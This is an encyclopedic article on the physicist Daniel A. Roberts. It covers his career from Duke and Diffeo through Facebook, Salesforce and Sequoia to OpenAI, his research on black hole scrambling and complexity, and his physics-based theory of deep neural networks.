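# The career and work of Daniel A. Roberts, from black hole physics to deep learning theory and OpenAI

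## Education, research posts and companies up to 2024

Daniel A. "Dan" Roberts is an American theoretical physicist who leads the Frontiers group at OpenAI. His early research was on black holes and chaos in quantum systems. While still a graduate student he co-founded Diffeo, a company whose software looked for information missing from a user's documents, and he later wrote *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* with the physicist Sho Yaida. Many theoretical physicists have moved into AI laboratories in recent years. Roberts's career is of interest because he also tried to apply physics to AI, asking whether the methods that explain gases could explain how machines learn.

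In his own accounts of his career, Roberts gives the order of his posts but few dates, so several of the date limits below are based on the affiliations he gave on papers and at talks.

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| Until 2009 | Undergraduate, Duke University |
| 2009–2011 | Marshall Scholar, Cambridge and then Oxford |
| About 2011–2016 | PhD student in physics, MIT |
| 2012–2019 | Co-founder of Diffeo and its chief technology officer (exact dates in that role unknown) |
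| 2016 to about early 2018 | Postdoc, Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
| By February 2018, until some time before August 2019 | Research scientist, Facebook AI Research, New York |
| From 2019, end date unknown | Principal researcher, Salesforce |
| Probably from 2020 | Research affiliate, later visiting scientist, MIT Center for Theoretical Physics |
| Start date unknown, until May 2024 | AI Fellow, Sequoia Capital |

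### Invisibility cloaks and two years in England

At Duke, Roberts majored in physics and in electrical and computer engineering. He did his research with David R. Smith, who built the world's first working "invisibility cloak", according to Duke University's *David R. Smith*. Smith's field is metamaterials, artificial structures that bend waves in ways ordinary materials do not, and Roberts worked on transformation optics, the method for designing them. The equations of electromagnetism keep their form under a change of coordinates, as long as the electric and magnetic properties of the medium also change to match. A designer can therefore write down a coordinate change that opens a hole in space, calculate which material would steer light the same way, and build that material so that waves flow around anything in the hole.

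This work won him a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for two years of graduate study in the United Kingdom. In the Duke Chronicle's *Liu, Roberts get Marshall Scholarship* (2008), he described plans to study mathematics at Cambridge for a year and then spend a year with John Pendry, the physicist he credited with inventing transformation optics. Duke University's *Dan Roberts*, an announcement from April 2009, still listed theSECOND year as one with Pendry at Imperial College London, but he went to Oxford instead. At Cambridge he took Part III of the Mathematical Tripos, a one-year advanced course, and concentrated on high-energy physics. At Oxford, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Daniel Roberts, PhD*, he applied category theory (the mathematics of structures and the maps between them) to topological quantum computing, a proposed way of protecting quantum information by storing it in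 the pattern that particles trace around one another. He had therefore moved from cloaks to quantum information, on which much of his later physics depends, before he began his doctorate.

Roberts also changed his mind about artificial intelligence while in England. At Duke he had taken a course in the older, rule-based kind, in which a programmer writes down what to do in each case, and he "wrote it off", as he recalled in Sequoia Capital's October 2024 podcast interview, *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*. In 2010 or 2011 he came across machine learning, in which the programmer writes a flexible algorithm and examples shape it. This seemed to him like something a physicist could work on.

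### Diffeo and the search for missing knowledge

In 2009 Roberts also won a fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, which funds American doctoral students in the sciences. The fellowship was worth about $250,000 over five years. He deferred it for two years to go to England, so he would have started his PhD at MIT in 2011.

The fellowship also led to the company. The Hertz Foundation's *How Hertz Helped an AI Company Take Shape* (2022) traces Diffeo to a bus ride in July 2010, when Roberts sat next to John Frank on the way to a workshop for fellows in Virginia. Frank was an older fellow who had just sold MetaCarta, a company that linked text documents to maps. At the next year's workshop, the organizers put them in a brainstorming group with Max Kleiman-Weiner, who studied computational cognitive science at MIT, and told each group to draft a future TED talk. The three began to wonder whether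 software could predict what people would add to Wikipedia next.

Roberts co-wrote *Building an Entity-Centric Stream Filtering Test Collection for TREC 2012* with Frank, Kleiman-Weiner and others. They wrote code to go through Wikipedia's edit history and measure how long editors took to cite a news article. For about 60,000 web pages cited in articles on living people, the median delay was over a year, and some delays were far longer. Delays are long because an encyclopedia has many more subjects than editors, and there is more news about those subjects than anyone can read.

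To find out whether machines could help, the three proposed a competition called Knowledge Base Acceleration (KBA) to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has research groups run their search systems on shared data. The competition ran from 2012 to 2014.

In the first year, each team received a list of 29 "entities" (27 people and two organizations), each with a Wikipedia article. Teams also received a stream of more than 400 million time-stamped documents (news, blogs, forum posts and shared links) covering 4,973 consecutive hours from October 2011 to April 2012. NIST's assessors had already rated documents from before January 2012, and teams could use those ratings to tune their systems. From January 2012 on, each system had to process the stream one hour at a time, using only information that existed by that hour. For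 every hour, it listed pairs of documents and entities and gave each pair a confidence score of up to 1,000.

The organizers then compared these lists with the assessors' verdicts. An assessor could rate a document as garbage, neutral, relevant or central. Only central documents, those the assessor would cite in the entity's Wikipedia article, counted as hits. For example, an article about the journalist Charlie Savage was central, but one he wrote was at most relevant. The final score was the F1 measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a system's picks that were right and R is the share of the right documents that it picked, so a system needed both to be high to score well.

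The organizers' site, TREC KBA, lists 43 entries from 11 teams that year. The best reached F1 scores in the high 30s or low 40s out of 100, and some of the high scorers did little more than match names. Disagreement among the human judges limited how high scores could go. Two assessors agreed about 98 percent of the time on whether a document mentioned someone, but only about 70 percent of the time on whether it was central. Frank and his co-organizers saw these differences as part of the task rather than as sloppy work, since people disagree about what is worth citing.

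For 2013 the organizers enlarged the stream to 12,000 hours and a billion documents and quadrupled the number of entities, as they report in NIST's *Proceedings* for that year. They also added a harder task, detecting when a particular fact about an entity changed, such as where a musician would next perform. NIST's *Overviews* of the 2013 and 2014 tracks list Roberts among the coordinators, under MIT in 2013 and Diffeo in 2014.

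Roberts, Frank and Kleiman-Weiner had founded Diffeo in 2012, at first to gather the documents for the competition, with Roberts as chief technology officer. The name is short for "diffeomorphism", a smooth and reversible mapping of one space onto another, which is also the kind of coordinate change used to design a cloak. Some lists of founders add Jason Briggs, Emily Pavlini and Aaron Taylor, who came from Meta (unrelated to Facebook), a small search company that Diffeo bought in 2016. Frank cared about the problem partly because his Google alerts for "John R. Frank" kept bringing him news of other people. Roberts had much the same problem, and publishes with his middle initial because his name is so common.

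The competition also led, by accident, to the company's main idea. Frank later told the Hertz Foundation that the first year's algorithms were "worse than random" because they buried the user in irrelevant links. That is a harsher judgment than the F1 scores suggest, but F1 does not measure the reader's time. Roberts had meanwhile written a simple baseline program that scored well, even though most of its results did not match the target article. He found that a sign error had reversed part of the ranking, putting obscure results at the top. These results were useful because someone who already knows a subject gains more from a related name missing from their notes than from the best match, and Diffeo built its product around ranking by novelty. The founders reported that by 2015 about one recommendation in three gave the user a useful new relationship, based on evaluation methods they had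 helped design.

The finished product scanned what a user was writing, for example in Word or Outlook, picked out the people and companies mentioned, and suggested related ones. Diffeo sold it to defense, intelligence and financial customers. In 2017 Diffeo joined a five-month program for startups run by Salesforce, the business software company.

### From black holes to neural networks

Roberts spent most of these years on physics. He finished his PhD in 2016 under Allan Adams. *CHAOS, holography, and other science* (2016) covers black holes, quantum chaos and computational complexity. Roberts, who told his Sequoia interviewers that he writes papers for the jokes, gave the work a title whose initials spell "chaos".

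He then became a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research center in Princeton, as part of It from Qubit, a Simons Foundation program on quantum information and gravity. The institute listed him as a Member, a temporary research appointment, for 2016–17 and again for 2017–18, when it also mentioned his interest in machine learning "with an eye towards applications in theoretical physics". *Operator growth in the SYK model* (Roberts, Stanford and Streicher, 2018), from February 2018, lists both the institute and Facebook AI Research as his affiliations. In March he returned to the institute as a visitor from Facebook to give a talk on applying physics to machine learning, *A Few Uses for Theoretical Physics in Machine Learning* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2018).

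Roberts had gone to Facebook to study neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight w, adds a number b called a bias, and applies a fixed function σ to the total, so that its output is σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and a large language model has many billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds in an example, measures how wrong the output is (the "loss"), calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. After enough repetitions, the network gives good answers to inputs that were not in its training examples.

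Every step of this is simple, and a programmer can write it in a few lines, but it is hard to explain why a given set of billions of numbers produces a passable poem. Roberts thinks physicists have faced this difficulty before, and in the Sequoia Capital interview he gives the example of the air in a room. Engineers of the steam age knew that pressure, volume and temperature were related, and physicists later derived the rule from molecules. Temperature measures the average energy of the molecules' motion, and pressure is the combined push of their collisions with the walls. Averaging over all the molecules, without tracking any one of them, gives the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where P is pressure, V volume, N the number of molecules, k a constant and T temperature.

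Physicists call such a description an effective theory. It simplifies a system with very many parts by keeping the few quantities that matter at large scale, and it need not be exact. Roberts points out that the ideal gas law is called "ideal" because it is wrong. Real molecules take up room and attract one another, and physicists can add corrections for that step by step. He compares a neural network's weights and biases to the molecules, and its behavior to the temperature and pressure. He says that the path from molecules to temperature and pressure is completely understood, and he holds what he calls the contrarian view that people can come to understand neural networks in the same way. But the molecules of a gas are interchangeable, while training sets each weight for a purpose, so it is not clear in advance that averaging over the weights keeps what matters. Roberts himself added that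 large language models do not simplify in exactly this way.

By August 2019 Roberts had left Facebook and was listing Diffeo Labs as his affiliation. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019), which he had partly written at Facebook, addresses the problem that a tiny change to an image, sometimes too small to see, can change a neural network's answer. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that describes how much each output changes when each input changes. The three added the sum of the squares of its entries to the loss, so that training favored networks whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. Computing that sum exactly takes one extra pass through the network for every possible answer, which is too slow when there are a thousand of them. They instead estimated it from a single random combination of the outputs, and training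 took only about 1.3 times as long as usual. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the size of the Jacobian fell from 32.9 to 1.1 while accuracy stayed at about 99 percent. Handwritten digits are an easy test, but the method also ran on larger sets of photographs. Roberts's work on black holes also studied how far a small disturbance spreads.

### Salesforce, MIT and Sequoia

Salesforce says it bought Diffeo in 2019 but does not give the month. Diffeo had 22 people. Roberts, Frank and Briggs were among those who moved to Salesforce, where the product became a feature called Einstein Relationship Insights. Kleiman-Weiner started another company, Common Sense Machines.

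Roberts wrote the textbook with Yaida while he was a principal researcher at Salesforce, and Cambridge University Press published it in 2022. He also had ties to academic physics again, though not as a professor. In a profile from before the book came out, he called himself a research affiliate of MIT's Center for Theoretical Physics and an affiliate of IAIFI, a National Science Foundation institute for work that joins AI and fundamental physics. His entry in The Org, a business directory, lists him as a visiting scientist at MIT since September 2020. That is his present title, and the entry probably also applies it to the years when he was a research affiliate.

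After Salesforce, Roberts became an AI Fellow at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm in California. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the firm, brought him there. Neither Roberts nor Sequoia gives a starting date. Roberts meant to start a second company, a sequel to Diffeo, and writes that he "tried and failed" to found it. He said in the interview that he had been looking for a startup with the right mix of research questions and business, and that he talked the options through with Maguire. Maguire then pointed him to OpenAI, arguing that it was now the place to be for AI, as the Manhattan Project had been for physicists in the 1940s. Roberts accepted the comparison for its scale and organization, but said he did not mean it to extend to the bomb's consequences.

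He recorded the interview on what he expected to be his second-to-last day at Sequoia. He mentioned that AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of biological molecules, had just come out. DeepMind announced it on May 8, 2024, which fits The Org's date of May 2024 for his move to OpenAI. He told his hosts he had "no idea" yet what he would be working on.

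## How black holes scramble information: the physics research

In his physics papers from 2014 to 2018, Roberts treats a black hole as a device that stores and processes information. In the introduction to his 2016 thesis, he explains this idea using a hard drive. Information needs something physical to carry it, so packing more of it into a fixed space takes more energy, and energy has mass. If an engineer kept increasing the capacity of a hard drive the size of a deck of cards, it would collapse into a black hole at about two and a half times the mass of the Earth. Roberts calculates that this black hole could hold about 10⁶⁷ bits, compared with about 10¹³ for an ordinary one-terabyte drive.

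The figure comes from a formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out in the 1970s. In units where the speed of light, ħ and Boltzmann's constant all equal 1, it reads S = A/4G. Here S is the black hole's entropy (the logarithm of the number of internal states it could be in), A is the area of its horizon (the surface from which nothing returns), and G is Newton's constant. It is odd that the entropy grows with area, because two hard drives hold twice as much as one, so one would expect storage to grow with volume. Gerard 't Hooft and Leonard Susskind concluded that a theory on the boundary of a region might describe everything inside it, and in 1997 Juan Maldacena found a specific example.

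Gauge/gravity duality, or holography, is the conjectured equivalence between a theory with gravity in a region of space and a quantum theory without gravity on its boundary. In Maldacena's example, the region is anti-de Sitter space, whose curvature makes it behave like a box with reflecting walls. A black hole inside corresponds to a hot, strongly interacting quantum system on the boundary. Calculations that are too difficult for the hot system can be manageable for the black hole, and sometimes the reverse is true. The conjecture has been heavily tested, but our universe is not anti-de Sitter space, so most of Roberts's results are about idealized black holes.

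### Scrambling and the quantum butterfly effect

Quantum mechanics does not allow a physical process to destroy information, so whatever falls into a black hole must leave a trace somewhere. Roberts compares this to burning an encyclopedia. The ash still determines the text in principle, but nobody can read an entry from a handful of it. Scrambling is the spreading of information through a quantum system until no small part of the system reveals it.

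Black holes seem to do this extremely fast. In ordinary matter a disturbance passes from neighbor to neighbor, so the time it needs grows with the width of the system. Patrick Hayden and John Preskill argued in 2007 that a black hole needs a time that grows only with the logarithm of its entropy, and Yasuhiro Sekino and Susskind then conjectured that nothing in nature is faster. The physicists Stephen Shenker and Douglas Stanford later calculated the time for black holes in anti-de Sitter space:

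t\* = (β/2π) log S, where β = ħ/(k_B T)

T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the formula gives about 3.5 milliseconds.

To see how a small disturbance spreads, physicists follow an operator, the mathematical object that stands for an action on a quantum system or a measurement of it. Let V act on one particle and W on another, far away. The commutator [W, V] = WV − VW is zero, because it makes no difference which acts first. Now let time pass. The evolved operator is

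W(t) = e^(iHt) W e^(−iHt)

where H is the Hamiltonian, the operator for the system's energy, which drives its evolution (ħ is 1 here). Read from right to left, the formula runs the system forward for a time t, applies W, and runs the system back. If W did nothing, the two runs would cancel. Expanding the formula shows what happens when it does something:

W(t) = W + it[H, W] − (t²/2)[H, [H, W]] + …

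Each further commutator with H can bring in more particles, so an operator that began on one particle turns into a sum of products acting on many. Once W(t) has reached V's particle, the order of the two matters. The squared commutator measures how much:

C(t) = −⟨[W(t), V]²⟩

The brackets mean an average over the hot state, and the minus sign makes the result positive. C starts at zero. For simple operators whose square is 1, C equals 2 minus twice the real part of ⟨W(t) V W(t) V⟩. This average is called the out-of-time-order correlator because its operators alternate between later and earlier times. It starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as C rises to about 2.

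The commutator is linked to chaos through its counterpart in classical mechanics, the change in a particle's later position per unit change in its starting position. In a chaotic system this grows exponentially, which is the butterfly effect. In the quantum systems Roberts studied, C likewise grows as e^(λt) at first. But Roberts calls a system chaotic only if C becomes large and stays large for almost every choice of simple W and V. Maldacena, Shenker and Stanford showed that quantum mechanics limits the growth rate to λ ≤ 2πk_B T/ħ. Black holes that obey Einstein's theory reach this limit exactly. At room temperature, the limit allows growth by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 4 femtoseconds.

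Anatoly Larkin and Yuri Ovchinnikov had used the squared commutator in 1969, but Shenker and Stanford realized that a particle falling into a black hole is an instance of the butterfly effect. Roberts writes that his thesis is indebted to their work. In a footnote, he thanks Shenker for his help but describes him as "not (yet) a collaborator", and Roberts's publication lists show no joint paper with him. Roberts did collaborate with Stanford, who he says essentially became his second advisor while still a graduate student himself.

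### How fast a disturbance spreads

Shenker and Stanford had mostly studied disturbances that hit the whole horizon evenly. In *Localized shocks* (2014), Roberts, Stanford and Susskind studied disturbances that start in one place.

They began with a computer simulation of eight quantum spins in a row, each interacting with its neighbors and with a magnetic field. One setting of the field made the chain chaotic, and another made it integrable, meaning exactly solvable and free of chaos. They started with an operator on the first spin and counted how many spins it had reached at each moment. The operator grew at a steady speed in both chains, although one might have expected chaos to slow the spread to something like diffusion. The chains differed only after the operator reached the far end, when it stayed spread out in the chaotic chain but began to shrink in the integrable one.

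For black holes the calculation uses gravity. Suppose a particle fell in at a time t before the present. The earlier it fell, the more energy it appears to have near the horizon, by a factor of e^(2πt/β). After about the scrambling time this factor overcomes the weakness of gravity, and the particle's energy forms a thin sheet along the horizon, a shock wave. Anything that crosses the sheet at a distance x from where the particle went in gets pushed along the horizon by an amount

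h(x) = e^((2π/β)(t − t\*) − μ|x|) / |x|^((d−2)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of the boundary theory, counting time, and μ is a constant set by d. The effect thus grows at the maximum rate, 2π/β, and weakens exponentially with distance. Where h is much smaller than 1, the later operator V hardly notices the particle. Where h reaches about 1, the commutator becomes large. Setting the exponent to zero gives the edge of the affected region, |x| = v_B(t − t\*), which moves outward at the butterfly velocity:

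v_B = √(d / (2(d − 1)))

With three dimensions of space and one of time, v_B is about 82 percent of the speed of light. A signal could in principle arrive sooner, but the disturbance has no large effect outside the slower cone set by v_B. Shenker and Stanford had already found the value of v_B. Roberts and colleagues showed that v_B sets the size of a growing operator and that it is not universal, since a correction to Einstein's equations changes it.

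The paper also compares the black hole's interior with a tensor network, which represents the operator W(t) as a grid of small operations. In this network, the forward and backward runs cancel wherever the disturbance has not arrived, leaving the shape of two cones glued together. The wormhole behind the horizon of the matching black hole has the same shape, apart from details smaller than the curvature scale of the space. The shapes also match when there are several disturbances at different times and places. This suggests that the interior is in some sense a picture of the computation that produced the quantum state.

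Roberts and Stanford then tested whether they could derive the butterfly effect without using the gravity side of the duality. In a paper on two-dimensional conformal field theory (a quantum theory that looks the same at every scale), they calculated the out-of-time-order correlator entirely on the boundary. For a theory with very many degrees of freedom, they found the same behavior that Shenker and Stanford had found from black holes.

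### A speed limit for computing

A hot system's temperature and other simple properties soon stop changing. But according to Einstein's equations, the wormhole behind the horizon keeps growing for a very long time. If holography is right, some quantity on the boundary must grow with it. Susskind proposed that this quantity is circuit complexity, the smallest number of simple operations, or gates, needed to build a given quantum state. Physicists expect complexity to keep rising for a time exponential in the entropy, long after scrambling ends.

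Stanford and Susskind had first matched complexity to the wormhole's volume, but this required choosing a length by hand for each kind of black hole. Brown, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity Equals Action*, replaced the volume with the action, the quantity from which physicists derive a system's equations of motion:

Complexity = Action/(πħ)

They calculate the action of the Wheeler–DeWitt patch, the region of spacetime covered by all the spatial slices that end on the boundary at the chosen time. For an uncharged, non-rotating black hole of mass M, the action eventually grows at a rate of 2Mc². This formula holds for black holes of any size in any number of dimensions, although the separate terms in the calculation depend on both. Complexity then grows by 2Mc²/(πħ) gates per second.

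That number was already familiar. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a perfectly distinguishable state. Seth Lloyd turned this into a proposed limit on computing, and Roberts and his co-authors adapted it to complexity:

gates per second ≤ 2E/(πħ)

For one kilogram of matter, E = mc² is about 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules and ħ is 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In the longer companion paper, *Complexity, action, and black holes*, Brown, Roberts and colleagues (2015) estimated that a 100-gram processor of the time performed about 10¹² operations a second, while the limit would allow 10⁵⁰. Nearly all of the processor's energy is in the mass of its atoms and is not used for computation.

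If the conjecture is right, black holes run exactly at the limit, and Roberts and his coauthors call them the fastest computers in nature. They add that this "does not mean that a black hole can beat you at chess." Someone would have to encode the problem in what they threw in and decode the answer from the radiation that came out, which for most problems would take at least as much work as solving them directly. The researchers concede that they have no tight argument that black holes are the fastest computers. A black hole must be the densest possible memory, because otherwise collapse could lower the total entropy, but no similar argument shows that a collection of processors would compute faster after collapsing into a black hole.

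The agreement with Lloyd's limit is also partly a matter of definition, because Roberts and his coauthors chose the factor of π and the count of gates depends on which gates one allows. However, the same factor works for every uncharged black hole, which was not built into the definition. The action also matched the expected behavior of complexity in a test with shock waves. A disturbance adds little complexity until it has had time to spread, because the forward and backward runs nearly cancel, and the action shows the same delay.

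Large black holes with a strong electric charge were a problem from the start, because their action appeared to grow faster than the limit allowed. Brown and colleagues replied that a cloud of charged particles should form around such black holes, which would change the lowest available energy and make the simple calculation unreliable. *Complexity is Simple* (2017) returned to the charged case and concluded that the growth of the action must correspond to something more refined than circuit complexity.

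A broader objection came from *Does Complexity Equal Anything?* (2021), which presents an infinite family of geometric quantities that all grow steadily at late times and show the delay after a disturbance. *Complexity Equals Anything II* (2022) extends the family to include both the volume and the action as special cases, so these two tests don't single out the action. In *Complexity Equals (Almost) Anything*, Myers and Ruan (2024) defend this freedom as a natural feature of the subject. They argue that circuit complexity has no unique value either, since it depends on the starting state, the permitted gates and the weight assigned to each gate, so its counterpart in gravity should be equally flexible.

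This is a reasonable defense of the general idea that complexity corresponds to the geometry of the interior. It gives less support to the speed limit. At high temperature, the growth rates in the family are proportional to the black hole's mass, but the constant of proportionality depends on the definition of complexity. The exact figure of 2E/(πħ) therefore depends on which definition is chosen, and the tests do not single one out.

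### How random is chaos?

In two papers with Beni Yoshida, a quantum information theorist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, Roberts examined the link between scrambling and the butterfly effect. Hayden and Preskill had defined scrambling by where information ends up, whereas the butterfly effect is described by commutators, and it was not obvious that the two always occur together.

Hosur, Qi and colleagues (2016), in *Chaos in quantum channels*, connected them by treating a process as if it were a state, with its input and output as two entangled halves. Take one qubit (a quantum bit) of the input, A, and divide the output into two halves, C and D. Mutual information, I, measures how much one part reveals about another. The tripartite information is

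I₃ = I(A:C) + I(A:D) − I(A:CD)

If the process leaves the qubit alone and it ends up in C, then C reveals 2 bits about it (the maximum for an entangled qubit), D reveals nothing, and the whole output reveals 2 bits, so I₃ = 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. If the process scrambles the qubit thoroughly, neither half reveals anything but the whole still reveals 2 bits, so I₃ = 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. A strongly negative value therefore means the information survives only in the output as a whole. Hosur and colleagues showed that the butterfly effect implies scrambling. When out-of-time-order correlators generally decay, almost every partial view of the output reveals next to nothing about any small part of the input.

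Hayden and Preskill had also modeled a black hole as a completely random operation. Roberts and Yoshida (2016), in *Chaos and complexity by design*, asked how close to random chaotic evolution really is. They used the notion of a k-design, a set of operations that nobody can tell apart from the set of all possible operations by any average involving up to k copies of the operation. The frame potential tests for this:

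F⁽ᵏ⁾ = (1/n_E²) Σ |tr(U†V)|²ᵏ

The sum covers all ordered pairs U, V from a set of n_E operations, and the trace, tr(U†V), measures how much U and V overlap. Fully random operations give the lowest possible value, k!, as long as k is no larger than the dimension of the quantum state space.

For example, a single qubit has four Pauli operators: I, which does nothing; X, which flips the qubit; Z, which reverses the sign of one of its two states; and Y, which combines X and Z. They form 16 ordered pairs. The trace of the product is 2 for the four pairs that match an operator with itself and 0 for the other twelve, so the frame potential is 4 × 2²ᵏ/16, or 4ᵏ⁻¹.

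| k | Four Pauli operators | Fully random operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

The Pauli operators are indistinguishable from random for k = 1 but not for k = 2, which fits their physical effect. Applying a random Pauli operator to every qubit in a system erases the information that can be read from each qubit alone, but it never entangles two qubits, so it cannot scramble information.

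Roberts and Yoshida proved that the frame potential is proportional to the average squared size of out-of-time-order correlators with 2k operators. The smaller these correlators are, the closer the set is to random. Longer correlators therefore detect finer kinds of randomness than the usual four-operator correlators. In *Free Mutual Information and Higher-Point Out-of-Time-Ordered Correlators*, Wang (2026) gave the longer correlators a physical interpretation using a new entropy-based measure of chaos.

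The frame potential also bounds complexity. Someone who builds circuits by making one of m choices at each step can make at most mᶜ different circuits in C steps, and a set with a low frame potential must contain many different operations. For n qubits, and counting complexity in yes-or-no choices, this gives

Complexity ≥ 2kn − log₂ F⁽ᵏ⁾

For the four Pauli operators with k = 1, the bound is 2 − 0 = 2, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one of four. For a k-design on many qubits, the bound grows roughly in proportion to both k and the number of qubits, n.

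Roberts and Yoshida warn that the true complexity may often be far higher than the bound. The bound also applies to sets of operations, while a black hole evolves under one fixed law. They calculated the frame potential for a set consisting of a single system's evolution sampled at all times. For typical energy levels it is k! × dᵏ, where d is now the number of dimensions of the state space. That is dᵏ times the random value, so a fixed law never produces full randomness in this sense. They showed that chaos is linked to complexity for random sets of operations, but the steady growth of complexity inside a single black hole remained an expectation.

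### Operator growth and laboratory tests

Roberts's last paper in this line, from his postdoctoral years, examines the growth of the operator W(t) in more detail. It uses the Sachdev–Ye–Kitaev (SYK) model, in which many particles called Majorana fermions interact in small random groups, with no notion of distance between them. The model is popular because physicists can solve much of it by hand and because, at low temperature, it reaches the same limit on chaos as a black hole. Roberts and colleagues calculated the full probability distribution of an operator's size, meaning the number of fermions in each of its terms. As the system scrambles, the distribution shifts toward larger sizes, exponentially fast at first. The team simulated 30 fermions and derived an explicit formula for many fermions interacting in large groups.

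Other physicists have since studied cases that this work left open. *Quantum Epidemiology* (2018) extends the calculation to finite temperature, where a single fermion has an effective size below one, and models operator growth as an epidemic. *Operator Size Distribution in Large N Quantum Mechanics of Majorana Fermions* (2022) covers the whole process, including the late stage when growth levels off. In *Chaos, Entanglement and Measurement* (2025), Tiutiakina applied the frame potential to a version of the SYK model whose interactions fluctuate in time and identified collective motions that delay its approach to randomness.

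Experimenters can now measure out-of-time-order correlators directly. This is difficult because they must effectively run the system backward in time by reversing every interaction with great precision. Groups have done this with nuclear spins and trapped ions since 2017, and in 2025 Google's quantum computing group published measurements of longer correlators on a superconducting chip. The experiments confirm that scrambling happens and that the correlator detects it, but they do not test holography, because none of the systems studied is a black hole.

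Much of the recent work is on easier ways to measure out-of-time-order correlators (OTOCs). Emori and Tajima (2025), in *Measuring out-of-time-order correlators on a quantum computer*, compared three methods on the trapped-ion computer reimei, using a chain of spins in a thermal state. One rewinds the system's evolution, one uses weak measurements that barely disturb the system, and one, which nobody had demonstrated before, infers the correlator from how irreversible the process is. *Reconstructing Pure-State OTOCs from Forward-Time Linear Response* (2026) describes how to recover the correlator from a system's response while the system runs only forward in time.

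Other research has addressed different questions. *Non-Unitary Quantum Butterfly Effect* (2026) combines theory and experiment to show that measuring qubits partway through a circuit qualitatively changes how the butterfly effect spreads and fades. *Correlation-enhanced metrology from scrambling dynamics in a solid-state spin system* (2026) uses scrambling to make a sensor more precise.

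## A theory of deep neural networks borrowed from physics

In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) used the no-free-lunch theorem to explain both halves of his title. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible black-and-white images of nine pixels, and 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible rules for labeling each image "cat" or "not cat". The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. According to the theorem, no learning method does better than guessing on unseen images when averaged over all these rules. People and machines can still learn because the rules they need to learn are a tiny and highly structured minority. Pictures of cats, for example, share whiskers and pointy ears. Roberts argued that AI is hard because nobody can say precisely what structure a neural network exploits.

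Physicists could have faced the same problem. In a system of 100 particles, any group of them might interact with a strength of its own, and someone would have to measure every one of those strengths. Each restriction on the theory cuts the number:

| Restriction | Strengths to measure for 100 particles |
|---|---|
| None | About 10³⁰ |
| Particles interact only in pairs | 4,950 |
| Only neighbors on a ring interact | 100 |
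| All neighbors interact equally strongly | 1 |

Experiments support restrictions of this kind in our universe, so a physicist who measures the electron's charge on Earth also knows it on the Moon. Roberts calls this property sparsity, meaning that a theory describes far more experiments than it has parameters.

Learning problems come with no such guarantee. Roberts infers that the problems neural networks solve must have some hidden simplicity, because otherwise the networks would fail. He proposes to look for it by deriving an effective theory from the weights and biases. But the networks' success shows only that some structure exists, and that structure might be too complicated for a person to write down.

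### Random weights and infinitely wide networks

Roberts had already worked on parts of the problem. In 2018, with Guy Gur-Ari and Ethan Dyer, he found that gradient descent, which lowers a network's loss step by step, soon moves mostly along a few directions, about as many as the categories the network must tell apart. His 2019 work on robust learning made networks less sensitive to small changes in their input. In 2021 he calculated how training on small random batches of examples, instead of the whole set at once, reduces the gap between a network's errors on new data and on its training data.

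The book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) grew out of the two physicists' research with the mathematician Boris Hanin. It mostly covers multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The number of neurons per layer is the width, n, and the number of layers is the depth, L.

Their target is the function that a network computes after training. Write θ for the random starting parameters, θ\* for the trained ones and f for the output. Leaving out the bookkeeping for many parameters, the trained output is

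f(x; θ\*) = f + (θ\* − θ)f′ + ½(θ\* − θ)²f″ + …

where f and its derivatives on the right belong to the untrained network. This looks hopeless to calculate. The series never ends, every random start gives a different f, and θ\* depends on the data and on every detail of the training.

Roberts and Yaida therefore calculate a probability distribution over all the networks that random starting weights could produce. A program draws each starting weight from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean zero and variance C/n, where C is a number the engineer chooses. Each neuron adds up n random contributions. By the central limit theorem, a sum of very many independent random numbers is approximately Gaussian. If the width is infinite, the signals are exactly Gaussian and the neurons in a layer are independent of one another.

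In this limit, all the terms after f′ vanish and the result of training has an exact formula. The description is also sparse. A general distribution over a network's outputs for 100 different inputs could need about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, but a Gaussian one needs only the correlations between pairs of inputs, on the order of 100². Radford Neal described the limit for networks with one hidden layer in 1996, and other researchers later extended it to deep networks.

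### How large the first weights should be

The infinite-width limit already answers a practical question, which is what value of C to choose. Take a network whose neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and set the biases to zero. Let K be the mean square of the total entering a neuron. The totals are positive half the time, so the mean square of what comes out is K/2. A neuron in the next layer adds up n of these outputs, each multiplied by a weight with variance C/n, which gives

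K(next layer) = n × (C/n) × K/2 = (C/2)K

Each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by C/2, and small deviations compound:

| C | Factor per layer | Signal after 10 layers | Signal after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 60% of the original | 0.6% of the original |
| 2 | 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.6 times the original | About 130 times the original |

The same factor multiplies the squared difference between the signals from two very similar inputs. If C is too small, the two signals become nearly indistinguishable in a deep network, and if C is too large, the numbers grow extremely large. Physicists describe a system balanced between growth and decay as critical.

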